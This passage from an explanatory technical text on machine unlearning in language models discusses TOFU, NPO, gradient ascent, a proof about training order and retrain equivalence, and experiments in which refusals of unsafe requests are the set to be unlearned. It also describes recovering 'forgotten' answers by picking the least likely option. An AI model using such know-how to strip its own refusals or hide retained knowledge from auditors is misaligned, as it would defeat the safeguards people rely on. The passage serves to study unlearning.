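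More training can also make a correct answer conspicuously unlikely. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 of TOFU's forget questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers reworded. After NPO, when the model gave an option a very low probability, that option was often correct. Someone who knew about the unlearning could therefore recover the answer by choosing the least likely option. By Deeb and Roger's definition, such a model still contains information about the fact, even though it would never state the answer.

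Adding a retain loss lets a run continue longer, but gradient difference still generally doesn't reach the retrained model. In the linear regression that Zhao and colleagues used to show this, no number of gradient-difference updates reaches the retrained model, but a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, reaches it exactly. For a large language model, calculating the curvature usually takes too much compute, and the approximation that the Newton step relies on may not hold.

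### When the right budget depends on the model's history

Two models trained on the same data in a different order may need different unlearning runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for this reason, no method can achieve retrain equivalence for all models trained in stages if it uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores the order of the stages. Retrain equivalence means that the unlearned model's predictions match those of the retrained model within a chosen tolerance.

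The proof concerns gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than examples. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the weights of two models trained in opposite orders. After $t$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where $X$ contains the $k$ forget examples. Gradient ascent pushes a prediction away from its label faster the further away it already is, so any initial difference on the forget examples keeps growing. At 2% per update, it would be 3.6 times as large after 65 updates and about 20,000 times after 500. Beyond some point, the two models are too far apart for both to be near the same retrained model.

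One objection is that retraining would also happen in stages, so each order should have its own reference. This weakens the argument for short runs, but after long runs the unlearned models still can't both stay close to their references, because the gap between the references is fixed while the gap between the models keeps growing. However, little follows from the theorem about milder methods, because gradient ascent has no stable end point in linear regression, so even a single model would eventually move far from its reference.

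Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on language models, including runs with NPO and SimNPO. They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and each of four copies of a model learned them at a different point in the sequence. The researchers then gave all copies of a model the same one-epoch unlearning run. The table shows how far the average log-probability of the refusals fell in two of the Llama models.

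| Stage in which the model learned the refusals | 1B, gradient ascent | 1B, NPO | 8B, gradient ascent | 8B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Second | 5.3 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Third | 6.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Unlearning was slowest when it came immediately after the model had learned the target. The published results show this for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although the paper mentions only one exception. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, gradient ascent even made recently learned refusals more likely. High starting confidence, which slows gradient ascent, may explain part of this effect, but it cannot explain all of it, because some copies diverged even though their predictions had been nearly identical before unlearning.

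The order of training matters when choosing the number of unlearning updates from a benchmark. In TOFU experiments, unlearning usually starts right after the model has learned about the fictitious authors, the order that made unlearning slowest here. The same number of updates could be excessive for a model that has since gone through other training. It could also be too small if, for example, the facts appeared often in pretraining.

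The history still mattered with smaller budgets. The copies diverged within a few updates, and even with a lower learning rate for the two largest models, the changes in the copies' mathematics scores after unlearning differed by over 20 percentage points. But Yu and colleagues did not compare the copies with retrained models, so these results don't show how far each was from its reference. Their argument also does not cover distillation on general text or methods that use a retain set, which include most of the methods that preserved utility in earlier experiments.

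A final experiment tested whether the order of training also affects how far forgetting extends beyond the wording targeted for unlearning. Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent on only one wording. Both wordings became less likely than the refusal with two of the orders, but only the targeted wording did with the other four. This difference appeared after the fifth epoch and was clear by the tenth.
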